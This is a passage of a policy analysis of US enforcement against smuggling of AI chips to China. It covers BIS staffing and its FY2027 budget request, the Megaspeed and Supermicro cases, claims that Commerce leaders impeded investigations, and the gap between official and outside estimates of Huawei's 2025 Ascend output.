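Doubling the number of agents raises detection from 10% to 20%, but doubling it again has no effect because the agents have run out of leads. Even with plenty of agents and analysts, 60 of the 100 buyers escape detection, either because they left no trace or because a foreign government didn't help.

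The caseload figures suggest that BIS still has more leads than its agents can follow. GAO's numbers support this to some extent, since end-use checks grew about as fast as the enforcement staff. But a count that includes cases that led to charges and preventive actions, such as detained shipments and warning letters, grew by only 32%, less than the staff did.

According to Kessler, BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. Its annual budget was $191 million in both years, so more staff can't explain the twentyfold increase. Kessler credits the Trump administration's tougher approach. Some of the increase must also be due to chance in when cases settle, because a single settlement can exceed all the year's other penalties and agents may have spent years building the case. Decisions about which cases to close, and on what terms, can affect the penalty total more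 than the number of agents does.

But penalties are a poor measure of how many diverted chips BIS finds. Of the cases that Kessler listed as recent successes, one involved chipmaking equipment, another chip-design software, and a third micro-electronics and automotive software. Only the indictment over servers diverted through Southeast Asia concerned AI chips. In fiscal year 2024, BIS completed more than 700 detentions of suspect outbound shipments, worth about $313 million in total. The Supermicro hardware that prosecutors say employees diverted in that case was worth eight times as much.

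Separate data systems are another limit. GAO found that BIS processes licence applications in an unclassified system, while the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review them in a classified one. BIS keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a third site, which is also classified and which only a limited number of reviewers can open. Energy officials said they sometimes don't know that a report on a buyer exists. Reviewers at other agencies have at times recommended denying a licence partly to start the formal dispute procedure, because everyone gets more information once it begins.

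GAO was looking at licence reviewers, so BIS's own investigators may have better access. Still, if an Energy Department official can miss a report on the buyer they are reviewing, probably nobody routinely compares all the licences, export declarations and check reports for the same group of companies. Hiring more agents wouldn't fix that, but software might, fairly cheaply. BIS asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget request to begin modernising its systems, and in June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that would authorise $25 million a year of BIS's funds for modern applications and systems through 2029.

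The third limit is foreign consent. However many agents BIS has, they can't search a warehouse in Johor or arrest its owner. A resident officer in Kuala Lumpur could get to know the local police and customs service, visit at shorter notice, and perhaps hear of a resale before the servers leave the country. But Malaysia would still decide what the officer may see. In China, where the Ministry of Commerce has to arrange each check, ten more officers in Beijing might produce hardly any extra visits. They also couldn't make the Chinese police investigate sales that are legal under Chinese law.

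Staffing is probably the main limit on following up the leads BIS already has, many of which involve companies in the United States or cooperating countries. It is probably not the main limit on finding chips that have already reached China. BIS could settle part of the question by publishing how many chip-related leads it receives each year and how many it closes without investigating.

### The 2027 request

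BIS asked for $303 million for fiscal year 2026. The House Appropriations Committee proposed the full amount (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), while the Senate's version was $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). The final figure was $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). President Trump signed the funding act in January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year.

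BIS then asked for $450 million for 2027. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026) lists what the money would pay for:

| New positions | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement agents | 290 | Investigations |
| Analysts and similar staff | 57 | Finding leads and preparing cases |
| Engineers | 38 | Licence determinations and expert testimony |
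| Export control officers | 40 | End-use checks and liaison abroad |
| Tariff staff | 40 | Investigations into imports |

The 40 officers seem to be among the 290 agents. Kessler said the enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669, an increase of 370. The agents and analysts total 347, and counting the 40 officers separately would make 387, which is more than 370.

Law firms disagree about whether the 1,077 positions in the 2027 request are all new. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027* (2026) describes them as an addition, but they are almost certainly the total. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that BIS asked for "$450 million and 1,077 positions", and $450 million is the whole budget. A year earlier, BIS had asked for $303 million and 830 positions in the same way, and the tables in that request show 830 as the total, of which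 245 were new. The breakdown of the 2027 request is also consistent with 1,077 being the total. The new positions, made up of 370 in enforcement, 38 engineers and 40 tariff staff, add up to 448, which leaves 629 existing positions, slightly more than the 585 that BIS had in 2024.

More agents would make the most difference early in an investigation. An agent with ten cases instead of 26 can subpoena a seller's emails while the servers are still in Malaysia, rather than two years after they left. Speed also matters because BIS has five years to bring most cases. Sheppard Mullin notes that Peters, the head of export enforcement, supports extending the limit to ten years.

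The plan is better balanced than a call for more agents alone, since it also includes people to find leads and supply technical evidence. But it would add about five agents for every analyst, and in the hypothetical market of 1,000 buyers, choosing the right companies to visit mattered more than the number of visits. Whether 57 analysts are enough depends on how many good leads BIS already has waiting, which it hasn't published.

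A larger enforcement unit would also uncover more smuggling cases. Outside analysts would then have to assume a higher detection rate, or they would mistake better enforcement for more smuggling.

### Would the agents pay for themselves?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that more enforcement agents at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would pay for themselves through higher fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Sheppard Mullin quotes his estimate that agents bring in between 3 and 10 times their cost each year.

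The request includes $151.9 million for the 290 agents, or about $520,000 each. Divided among around 150 agents, penalties came to $2.2 million per agent in 2025, roughly four times that cost, and about $107,000 per agent in 2024, a fifth of that cost. Lutnick's claim therefore holds for a year with large settlements, but not for every year. There also may not be enough large violations for 290 more agents to bring in as much as the existing ones did in 2025.

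Fines could also draw agents towards the wrong cases. Cadence, a large American maker of chip-design software, paid $95 million, but a front company in Malaysia that has already sold its servers and closed its bank account can't pay anything. If Congress judged an enforcement unit by the fines it collected, the unit would have a reason to pursue companies like Cadence, even if the front company had moved more chips into China.

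### The case for more licensing staff

Sheppard Mullin objects that BIS wants to spend nearly all of the increase on enforcement, and says the request includes nothing about the licensing backlog or better guidance for exporters. The firm advises exporters, who want faster licences, so this is partly its clients' complaint, but the figures support it. Kessler described the 38 new engineers in the licensing unit as support for enforcement, and the only other addition there is the tariff staff. The unit has also launched more than a dozen tariff investigations, on products from copper to drugs, which compete with export licensing for managers' attention.

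In its 2026 request, BIS proposed to deal with limited staffing by dropping unnecessary licence requirements and moving people to the riskiest transactions. That could work for many goods, but BIS has been adding requirements for AI chips, most recently with the November 2026 rule, and its staff have to read the new applications.

These applications are also the government's best record of where lawfully sold chips are meant to go, so the objection matters for counting chips as well as for business. If BIS collects the names of thousands of remote users and nobody has time to compare them with company registers, the names will help prosecutors after a scheme is discovered but won't help anyone discover it. Clear guidance would also save agents' time, since a company that understands the rule is less likely to break it by accident and give them another lead to investigate.

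### What Congress has done

ARI (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, urged the appropriations committees in April to fund the increase. In May the House Appropriations Committee agreed to the full $450 million in *H.R. 8845* (2026). On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft with $414.2 million, which would give BIS about five-sixths of the increase it wanted. The two chambers are much closer than a year earlier, so a large increase looks likely if Congress passes a full-year bill.

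Congress has not yet passed a full-year budget for BIS. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October under a stopgap law that runs until 11 December (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Such laws generally hold agencies at the previous year's level, which for BIS is an annual rate of $235 million. At the end of November, the most likely outcome was another stopgap (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House had suggested extending the funding to 31 March, and some Democrats preferred February. Either date would leave BIS's budget to the new Congress, in which Democrats will control the House.

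On 3 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took a first procedural step towards combining the stopgap funding bill with the annual defence bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Lawmakers want to attach the Chip Security Act to the defence bill. Congress could therefore order the Commerce Department to set up chip tracking and, in the same vote, hold BIS to last year's budget, unless negotiators make an exception for BIS.

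If the stopgap runs to 31 March, half the fiscal year will be over before BIS can start hiring on the new budget. The House bill would let BIS keep $180 million past September until it is spent, and the Senate draft would let it keep $94 million. But the enforcement unit grew by only 52 positions between 2024 and 2026, and it would now have to fill 370 while replacing the people who leave. New agents also need background checks and training, so many probably won't run their own investigations before 2028.

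## How long can government know before the public does?

US officials can know about a suspected smuggling operation for years before they discuss it in public. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in 2024 but did not publish its own account of the case until November 2026. In the Supermicro case, about ten months passed between the best-documented shipments to China and the indictment that described them. Smuggled chips add to China's stock when they arrive, so outside estimates that don't allow for undisclosed smuggling are too low until such cases become public.

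The evidence on Megaspeed consists of one official statement, trade records and accounts from many unnamed officials. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and by 1 December 2026 nobody had announced charges against it. The evidence on Supermicro comes mostly from an indictment, and the co-founder it names denies the charges.

### The Megaspeed timeline

From June 2024 to February 2026, Megaspeed spent at least $4.8 billion on servers and other hardware with Nvidia parts, according to trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). At $18,000 per H100e, the price in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 267,000 H100e. Some of the chips went to data centres in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese companies such as Alibaba, and US rules generally allowed this at the time. US officials suspect others went to China itself.

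| Date | Official side | Public side |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | — |
| Spring 2025 | Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive, is in contact with a Chinese intelligence officer, according to people who know the US intelligence reports | — |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed | — |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang | — |
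| September 2025 | Singapore asks the US for help with its own investigation | — |
| October 2025 | Officials brief President Trump about Alice Huang, according to unnamed sources | The New York Times reports that Commerce is investigating Megaspeed |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department takes over the case, according to press reports | — |
| By April 2026 | — | Bloomberg reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs (AI chips), of which Nvidia catalogued some 86,000 on site |
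| October 2026 | — | The New York Times reports US surveillance of Alice Huang |
| November 2026 | Commerce and Justice publish a joint statement, and Commerce blacklists Megaspeed | Newspapers report on how Commerce handled the case |

The entries for 2024, May and June come from the 16 November joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The departments said Commerce had noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring of chip diversion. If Megaspeed's purchases prompted the investigation, officials reacted within about seven months of the first purchase in the trade records.

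The public waited much longer. Commerce opened the case in 2024 but has not said in which month, so the first New York Times report came 10 to 21 months later and the joint statement 23 to 34 months later. The statement came only after a week of damaging press coverage. The departments wrote that they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but they didn't identify any report as wrong.

Their statement doesn't say how many chips were involved. The public now knows that BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, but not how many chips the agents found or how many they think went to China. Officials can therefore disclose that a case exists while still withholding the chip counts an analyst needs.

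Even less of the intelligence is public. *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, cites people with knowledge of the intelligence who said that Huang stayed in touch with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 until autumn 2026. The report also says she was under electronic surveillance. The same people said that US agencies hold shipping records that demonstrate her role in a network of Southeast Asian companies linked to possible smuggling. Those records might contain quantities, but no figure from them has been made public.

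Beijing denies that she is a spy. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that she was probably someone who shared information rather than a trained spy, and that US agencies were still working out her relationship with the ministry, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US investigates Nvidia partner Megaspeed over China spy suspicions*.

### Fifty thousand chips unaccounted for

Subtracting Nvidia's 86,000 from Bloomberg's 136,000 leaves 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion. This difference doesn't show how many chips Megaspeed smuggled to China, because the two figures measure different things and a chip can be in Bloomberg's figure but not in Nvidia's for ordinary reasons.

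Nvidia's staff could count only the chips at the sites they visited, so the 86,000 would leave out any in a warehouse, on an aircraft or in a data centre that they hadn't visited. These missing chips probably explain some of the gap, as Nvidia's account of its later warehouse visits suggests.

The dates of the inspection and the import figures also matter, because Megaspeed was importing hardware throughout the period. If 136,000 chips arrived over 20 months, the average was 6,800 a month. At that rate, an inspection that ended three months before the import figures did would miss about 20,000 chips that had not yet arrived.

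Trade records can also count a chip twice, for example when a server enters Malaysia and later moves to Indonesia. A chip that has left Megaspeed may not have gone to China, because until November 2026 Megaspeed could generally have sold servers without a licence to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent.

The following entries are invented, apart from the imports and Nvidia's count.

| | Chips |
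|---|---|
| Imports in trade records | 136,000 |
| Counted twice at a second border | −6,000 |
| Catalogued by Nvidia | −86,000 |
| Arrived after Nvidia's count | −14,000 |
| In warehouses | −15,000 |
| Sold lawfully to other companies | −5,000 |
| Still missing | 10,000 |

Other plausible entries would bring the last line to zero or leave it close to 50,000. The true number could be higher still, because Bloomberg's figure is a minimum and a company could smuggle chips after the inspectors had catalogued them.

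Two people who know Alice Huang claim that she helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, which is also hard to reconcile with these figures. If they are right, either Megaspeed imported far more chips than Bloomberg found, or at least 104,000 of them came through other companies.

Serial numbers could settle most of this. Nvidia or the server makers should have a number for each machine they supplied, and inspectors can read the numbers off the machines they find. Comparing the two lists would show which machines are missing, and if one later turned up in Shenzhen, its number could identify the original buyer. Nobody has published such a comparison.

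### While the case stayed secret

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the month of the inspection. But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed went on to import another $787 million of Nvidia hardware, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would be about 44,000 H100e, and about a sixth of the purchases in the trade records.

Other companies could still sell Nvidia's chips to Megaspeed after Nvidia decided to stop. Many of the chips reach data centres inside servers that other companies build and sell, and some of those companies may have been filling old orders. They also had no public notice from the US government that Megaspeed was a risk. The US Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked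 Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

Investigators often have good reasons to wait. Suspects who learn of an investigation can delete messages, move servers or leave the country, and announcing what an intercept revealed may end the interception. But waiting also lets the suspected trade continue. Once BIS had inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, the company knew that officials were interested in it, so there was less reason to keep that interest secret from server makers, although officials may still have been watching other companies in the network.

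Blacklisting a company requires less proof than convicting it, because officials need only reasonable cause to believe that it threatens US security or foreign policy interests. Ten days before Commerce acted, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "Commerce has the pen", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). His remark put responsibility for the timing on Commerce.

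The US also kept information from a partner government. Singapore says it received "limited information or assistance" after asking Washington for help in September 2025. CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months, but got little help* reports that Singaporean authorities held her passport for eight months, and its sources also described little American help. The joint statement mentions cooperation only in the June inspection, so it is consistent with Singapore's account.

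Singapore's police found too little evidence to conclude that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations in server purchases. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed, and Singapore has since barred her from returning. It is still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that she left on 30 August 2025.

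### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with conspiring to divert servers to China. The indictment, which does not charge Supermicro, describes a pass-through company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.

| Date | Official side | Public side |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The purchases begin; Commerce opens a case on a date it hasn't published | — |
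| March 2025 | — | Bloomberg reports that Singapore is investigating possible fraud in shipments of Nvidia chips, a case with other defendants |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | Servers worth $510 million go to China, according to the indictment; the date on which officials learned of this is unknown | — |
| Before March 2026 | Commerce agents bring in the FBI, according to a former law enforcement official | — |
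| March 2026 | Prosecutors announce the charges | Newspapers report the $2.5 billion and the $510 million |
| December 2026 | — | CBS News reports that the case began at Commerce |

The charges came about ten months after the shipments, but officials may not have known about the shipments for all of that time. According to the indictment, the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers for inspectors. An official who saw them may have left more confident in the buyer.

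The $2.5 billion in the indictment, about 141,000 H100e, is what the pass-through company bought. Prosecutors have explicitly placed only $510 million of that, about 29,000 H100e, in China. The other 112,000 H100e may have gone there too, but the indictment doesn't trace them. Prosecutors need enough well-documented shipments to convince a jury, and adding weaker ones would give the defence more to attack. The $510 million is therefore a reasonable minimum for the scheme if the allegations are true, and the $2.5 billion is a maximum.

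Press accounts often merge the two. Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026) describes the co-founder as charged with smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. An analyst who relied on that description would count almost five times as many chips in China as the prosecutors do. The $2.5 billion is also the price of whole servers, including their memory, ordinary processors and casing.

Senators used the case to question what Nvidia should have known. In a letter to Commerce posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, they argued that Nvidia can't outsource its duty to check buyers. They cited BIS guidance under which avoiding bad information about a customer makes a violation worse. If a seller avoids such information, the government loses one of its earliest sources, because sellers usually hear about odd orders before officials do.

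An arrest in October 2026 involved another $300 million of servers. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, that would be about 17,000 H100e, though an arrest doesn't show that the servers reached China.

### Did Commerce hold back its own investigators?

Former Commerce Department officials say some cases stayed out of public view because the department's leaders stopped them. In November 2026, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported former employees' claims that the department under Howard Lutnick had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. CBS News followed on 3 December with *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*.

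In the second report, four people familiar with Commerce's enforcement arm said that interference from Lutnick and others had frustrated investigators so much that they began taking cases to the FBI. Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, according to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).

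Raw Story reported that, according to one source, 50 or 60 investigations were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. A Commerce official said that cases on some high-volume exporters "just went away". A former law enforcement official said that export investigators had started the Supermicro case, and that agents don't normally bring in a partner "unless you are really stopped up".

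Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation that the secretary had interfered "completely false". Nvidia did not respond to CBS. In their November statement, Commerce and Justice had praised Lutnick's department for the Megaspeed investigation and said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

Both accounts could be partly right. Officials could have interfered with 50 investigations even though six others led to charges. But investigations also end because agents find nothing, and an agent who believed in a case may see its closure as interference. None of the sources is publicly named, and no document showing an order to drop a case has become public. Their count of 50 or 60 would be more persuasive if they had said how many of those cases involved solid evidence of diversion.

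### The call, the email and the restriction

The public record of Nvidia's contacts with Commerce is somewhat better. Bloomberg reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in the summer of 2025 to ask whether the bureau had been involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. In August, Teter emailed the agents on the Megaspeed case and said that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them.

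The email alarmed the agents, and some thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia broke government procedure and could taint the case, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). The agents declined to meet Nvidia. A Commerce official told the newspaper that, within hours of receiving the forwarded emails, Kessler instructed the agents to handle the case "strictly by the book". The official also said Kessler did not direct them to share information with the company.

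Nvidia says Teter contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. Neither side seems to dispute that the contacts took place, but they disagree about what the contacts were for and whether they affected the case.

The most serious claim is that Commerce then restricted its own staff. Several outlets have repeated it, but their accounts probably come from one piece of reporting, since Raw Story credits Bloomberg and YAC News links to the same November 2026 report. The outlets differ on how broad the restrictions were. Raw Story says BIS staff had to route all requests concerning Nvidia through Kessler in the weeks after Teter's call. YAC News describes an instruction to the investigators on the Megaspeed case and a separate order not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the department.

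Such a rule could be harmless, since a department may want one person to handle a company with dozens of matters before it, and investigators often avoid naming a suspect. But Nvidia holds the sales records that agents need to trace diverted chips, so whoever approves contact with Nvidia can slow almost any investigation of its customers. Commerce has not said who gave the instruction, on what authority, or whether it delayed anything. YAC News points out that the order of events doesn't prove Teter's call caused the instruction.

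Commerce stopped work on Megaspeed later in 2025 at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The New York Times' sources said the transfer was meant to protect the case from any suspicion of undue influence. If they are right, the halt at Commerce may have preserved the investigation. The joint statement gives no reason for the change and dates it only to after the June inspection.

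Brian Mast, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia's former chief executive told lawmakers that Tim Teter was where "the buck stops" on export compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*). The Justice Department subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, which is not an accusation of a crime. On 3 December Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, asked for a vote to subpoena Lutnick, who is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

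### Too few agents, or too little permission?

A BIS agent with 26 cases will leave some untouched even if every manager wants them solved. The same happens when an agent has plenty of time but their manager won't approve a request to Nvidia. From outside, both look like a file that nobody has opened for months. Handing a case to the FBI makes sense either way.

But the remedies differ. In the earlier example of 100 diverting buyers, BIS had time for 15 investigations, and ten succeeded. If managers stopped half of the 15, five would succeed, and Congress would have to pay for twice as many agents to get back to ten.

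The evidence points to both a lack of staff and a lack of permission. BIS's published caseloads and Kessler's testimony that the bureau was spread too thin suggest a lack of staff. The former official who told CBS that "we were not empowered" to enforce the law fully was describing a lack of permission. The contact restriction reported by Bloomberg, if correct, would be an example. In the bureau's licensing work, TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* lists staff losses and a lack of policy direction among the causes of delay.

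Comparing how quickly BIS's cases moved is a fairly simple way to tell a shortage of agents from leaders blocking cases that involved Nvidia. A shortage should slow all cases, whether they concern AI chips, firearms or machine tools. If leaders were blocking the Nvidia cases, those should have stalled while others of similar difficulty went ahead. BIS has the dates on which agents opened each case, asked for records and closed it. It could give congressional committees the figures for the Nvidia cases and the comparable ones without naming a suspect in public, and lawmakers could ask Lutnick for them on 17 December.

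On 16 November President Trump said of Lutnick and the Megaspeed matter, "He might have delayed it", but did not say why. US officials with direct knowledge of the briefings said Trump had heard about Alice Huang's links to Chinese intelligence at least twice before they became public, and had made clear that he did not want to intervene. If their account is accurate, the delay did not happen because the president was uninformed.

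### What the delay does to outside estimates

If officials discover smuggled chips at a steady rate, the amount they know about and the public doesn't is easy to work out:

undisclosed chips = chips discovered per month × months until disclosure

Suppose officials discover 5,000 H100e a month and disclose each case after 18 months. At any time, they will know of 90,000 H100e that the public doesn't. Cutting the delay to nine months would halve that. Real disclosures are much less even. The Supermicro indictment added about 29,000 H100e of alleged shipments to China to the public record in a single day.

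Undisclosed cases also complicate the detection rate. Outsiders who want a total have to divide the published cases by the share of all smuggled chips that those cases represent, and that share is smaller than the share investigators have noticed:

published share = share detected × share of detected chips that become public

If investigators and reporters had noticed 40% of all smuggled chips, but only half of those had become public, published cases would cover 20% of the total. A published count of 150,000 H100e would then imply 750,000 smuggled in all, but an analyst who divided by 40% would get 375,000. Epoch AI's median assumption of 25% could be right for published cases even if investigators know about considerably more.

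If leaders at Commerce stopped dozens of cases, as alleged, the published share for 2025 is lower than it would have been, and analysts who borrowed a rate from tax evasion or corporate fraud would underestimate the total. If agents closed those cases because they had no merit, no correction is necessary. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and they may not find out. The five-year limit on prosecution will expire for most 2025 violations by the end of 2030, and the files of cases that never led to charges can stay confidential after that.

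## Where have official and public figures diverged?

Huawei's 2025 output is one of the few parts of China's compute stock that US officials and outside analysts have both published figures for. In June 2025, one Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and another gave about the same figure for all advanced chips made in China. Several outside analysts expected around four times as many from Huawei alone. Officials and Nvidia have said a good deal about whether smuggling happens, but neither has published a total.

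The official side of both comparisons consists of testimony, one leaked assessment and company statements.

### The 200,000 figure

On 4 June 2025 Senator Chris Coons asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick how many advanced chips China would make that year. Lutnick answered that the Chinese "say they're making them and they are not". Coons then mentioned a Financial Times report of fewer than 400,000, and Lutnick said the number was "probably closer to 200,000", according to the transcript in Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*.

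Lutnick did not mention Huawei, define "advanced" or give a source. A minute earlier he had used the same number, 200,000, for the wafers he said American factories were making. A wafer is a disc of silicon from which a factory cuts dozens of large chips, and Lutnick mixed up the two words before correcting himself. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025), Bloomberg took his figure for China to cover advanced chips of the kind used in AI training or smartphones. The figure can't have included smartphone chips, because Huawei alone ships tens of millions of phones.

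Eight days later, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether 200,000 was the government's formal figure, and whether it covered Huawei or all Chinese AI chips. Zafar describes the exchange in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Kessler called it "our assessment" that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000". He projected that "most or all" of the chips would go to companies within China. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, a repost of a Reuters report, includes the full sentence.

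Kessler therefore gave an upper limit, for one company. Within hours, Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported the figure less precisely, stating that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000" Ascends.

An official's testimony may draw on classified work, but it is not a classified estimate. Kessler gave his number in answer to a question in an open hearing, without a range, source or level of confidence. It could have come from an intelligence assessment, BIS's own analysts or a consultant's report. If it was wrong, outsiders can infer very little from that about what the intelligence agencies believed at the time.

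### What the outside analysts counted

An analyst at the bank Mizuho Securities expected Huawei to ship more than 700,000 Ascend 910-series chips in 2025. Wccftech's *Mizuho* quotes the forecast, and TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) clarifies that it refers to shipments. TrendForce cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei was set to deliver more than 800,000 of its 910B and 910C chips.

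The most detailed estimate came in September 2025 from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascend chips and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Nvidia gave a higher figure in a report to the US government that The Wire China has reviewed, but Nvidia took its figures from outside groups, including SemiAnalysis.

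Some public estimates were lower. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000 chips.

| Figure for 2025 | Date | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably closer to 200,000" | 4 June 2025 | Lutnick, to the Senate | Advanced chips made in China |
| "At or below 200,000" | 12 June 2025 | Kessler, to the House | Huawei's capacity to produce Ascends |
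| 300,000 to 400,000 | By December 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans | AI chips that Huawei would produce |
| More than 700,000 | May 2025 | Mizuho | Shipments of the 910A, 910B and 910C |
| More than 800,000 | By June 2025 | Wall Street Journal | Planned deliveries of the 910B and 910C |
| 805,000 | September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | Finished Ascends, whoever made the silicon |
| 1 million | 2025 | Nvidia, to the government | AI chips that Huawei would sell |

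Analysts also mix up figures when they repeat them. McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to complete 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis's September article gives 805,000 for that year and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, so he seems to have mistaken the 2026 forecast for the 2025 one. The mistake made Kessler's figure look better supported than it was. The figure of 750,000 in Bresnick's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) is also easy to misread. It refers to Huawei's newest chips in 2026, not to its output in 2025.

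### How much of the gap is definition?

Kessler spoke of production capacity, while most of the outsiders counted deliveries or sales. On its own, this difference makes the gap harder to explain, because a company normally ships no more than it can produce. With a capacity of 200,000, Huawei could ship more than that only if it already had chips in stock.

Huawei did have a stock of dies, the pieces of silicon from which AI chips are made. Before 2025, it had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in Taiwan, in violation of US export controls. A packaging plant makes a finished chip by joining one or more dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data. The 910B has one die and the 910C has two. If Kessler meant only the chips that Chinese factories could make from scratch, he would have left out every 910C that Huawei assembled from the TSMC dies.

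Testing whether that could explain the gap requires converting SemiAnalysis's 805,000 finished chips into dies. The conversion assumes that every chip other than the 910C has one die.

| Chip | Finished chips | Dies per chip | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 653,000 | 2 | 1,306,000 |
| 910B and others | 152,000 | 1 | 152,000 |
| Total | 805,000 | | 1,458,000 |

If Chinese factories could supply the dies for exactly 200,000 910Cs, or 400,000 dies, the other 1,058,000 would have to come from TSMC. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of chips survive packaging, which raises the number of TSMC dies needed to about 1.3 million. SemiAnalysis also estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs. If TSMC made all of those dies too, they would have used up another 630,000 or somewhat more. The two years together would have required roughly 2 million dies, well within the 2.9 million that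 Huawei had.

So both sides could be right. Chinese factories may have been able to make 200,000 Ascends while Huawei finished 805,000.

But Kessler didn't say that he was leaving out chips with TSMC dies, and a member of Congress who heard him would have concluded that Chinese companies could expect at most 200,000 new Ascends that year. A chip counts toward the compute stock wherever its die was made. If a 910C is worth 0.75 H100e and a 910B half that, SemiAnalysis's figure comes to about 547,000 H100e and Kessler's to at most 150,000. The difference of roughly 400,000 H100e is about 60% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025.

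The other possible differences in definition explain much less:

- If the outsiders had counted dies and Kessler had counted finished 910Cs, halving 805,000 would still leave twice his ceiling. In any case, SemiAnalysis counted finished chips. If Kessler was the one counting dies, his figure shrinks to 100,000 910Cs and the gap grows.
- If Kessler meant only the 910C, the comparison is between 200,000 and 653,000, which removes a quarter of the gap. He said "Ascend", which is the name of the whole range.
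- Lutnick was answering a question about all of China. Including other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, would raise the outside figure and widen the gap.

If SemiAnalysis is roughly right about China's factories, "capacity" can't have meant their physical limit either. A 910C die measures about 665 square millimetres, so around 80 fit on a standard wafer. At Mizuho's estimated yield of 30%, 24 of them work. Huawei's 200,000 chips would have needed 400,000 good dies, or about 17,000 wafers a year (1,400 a month). SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 wafers a month on its most advanced lines by the end of 2025, so Huawei's chips would have needed about 3% of that. Kessler may have meant the share of SMIC's lines that Huawei would get for AI chips, or the number of chips it could find memory for.

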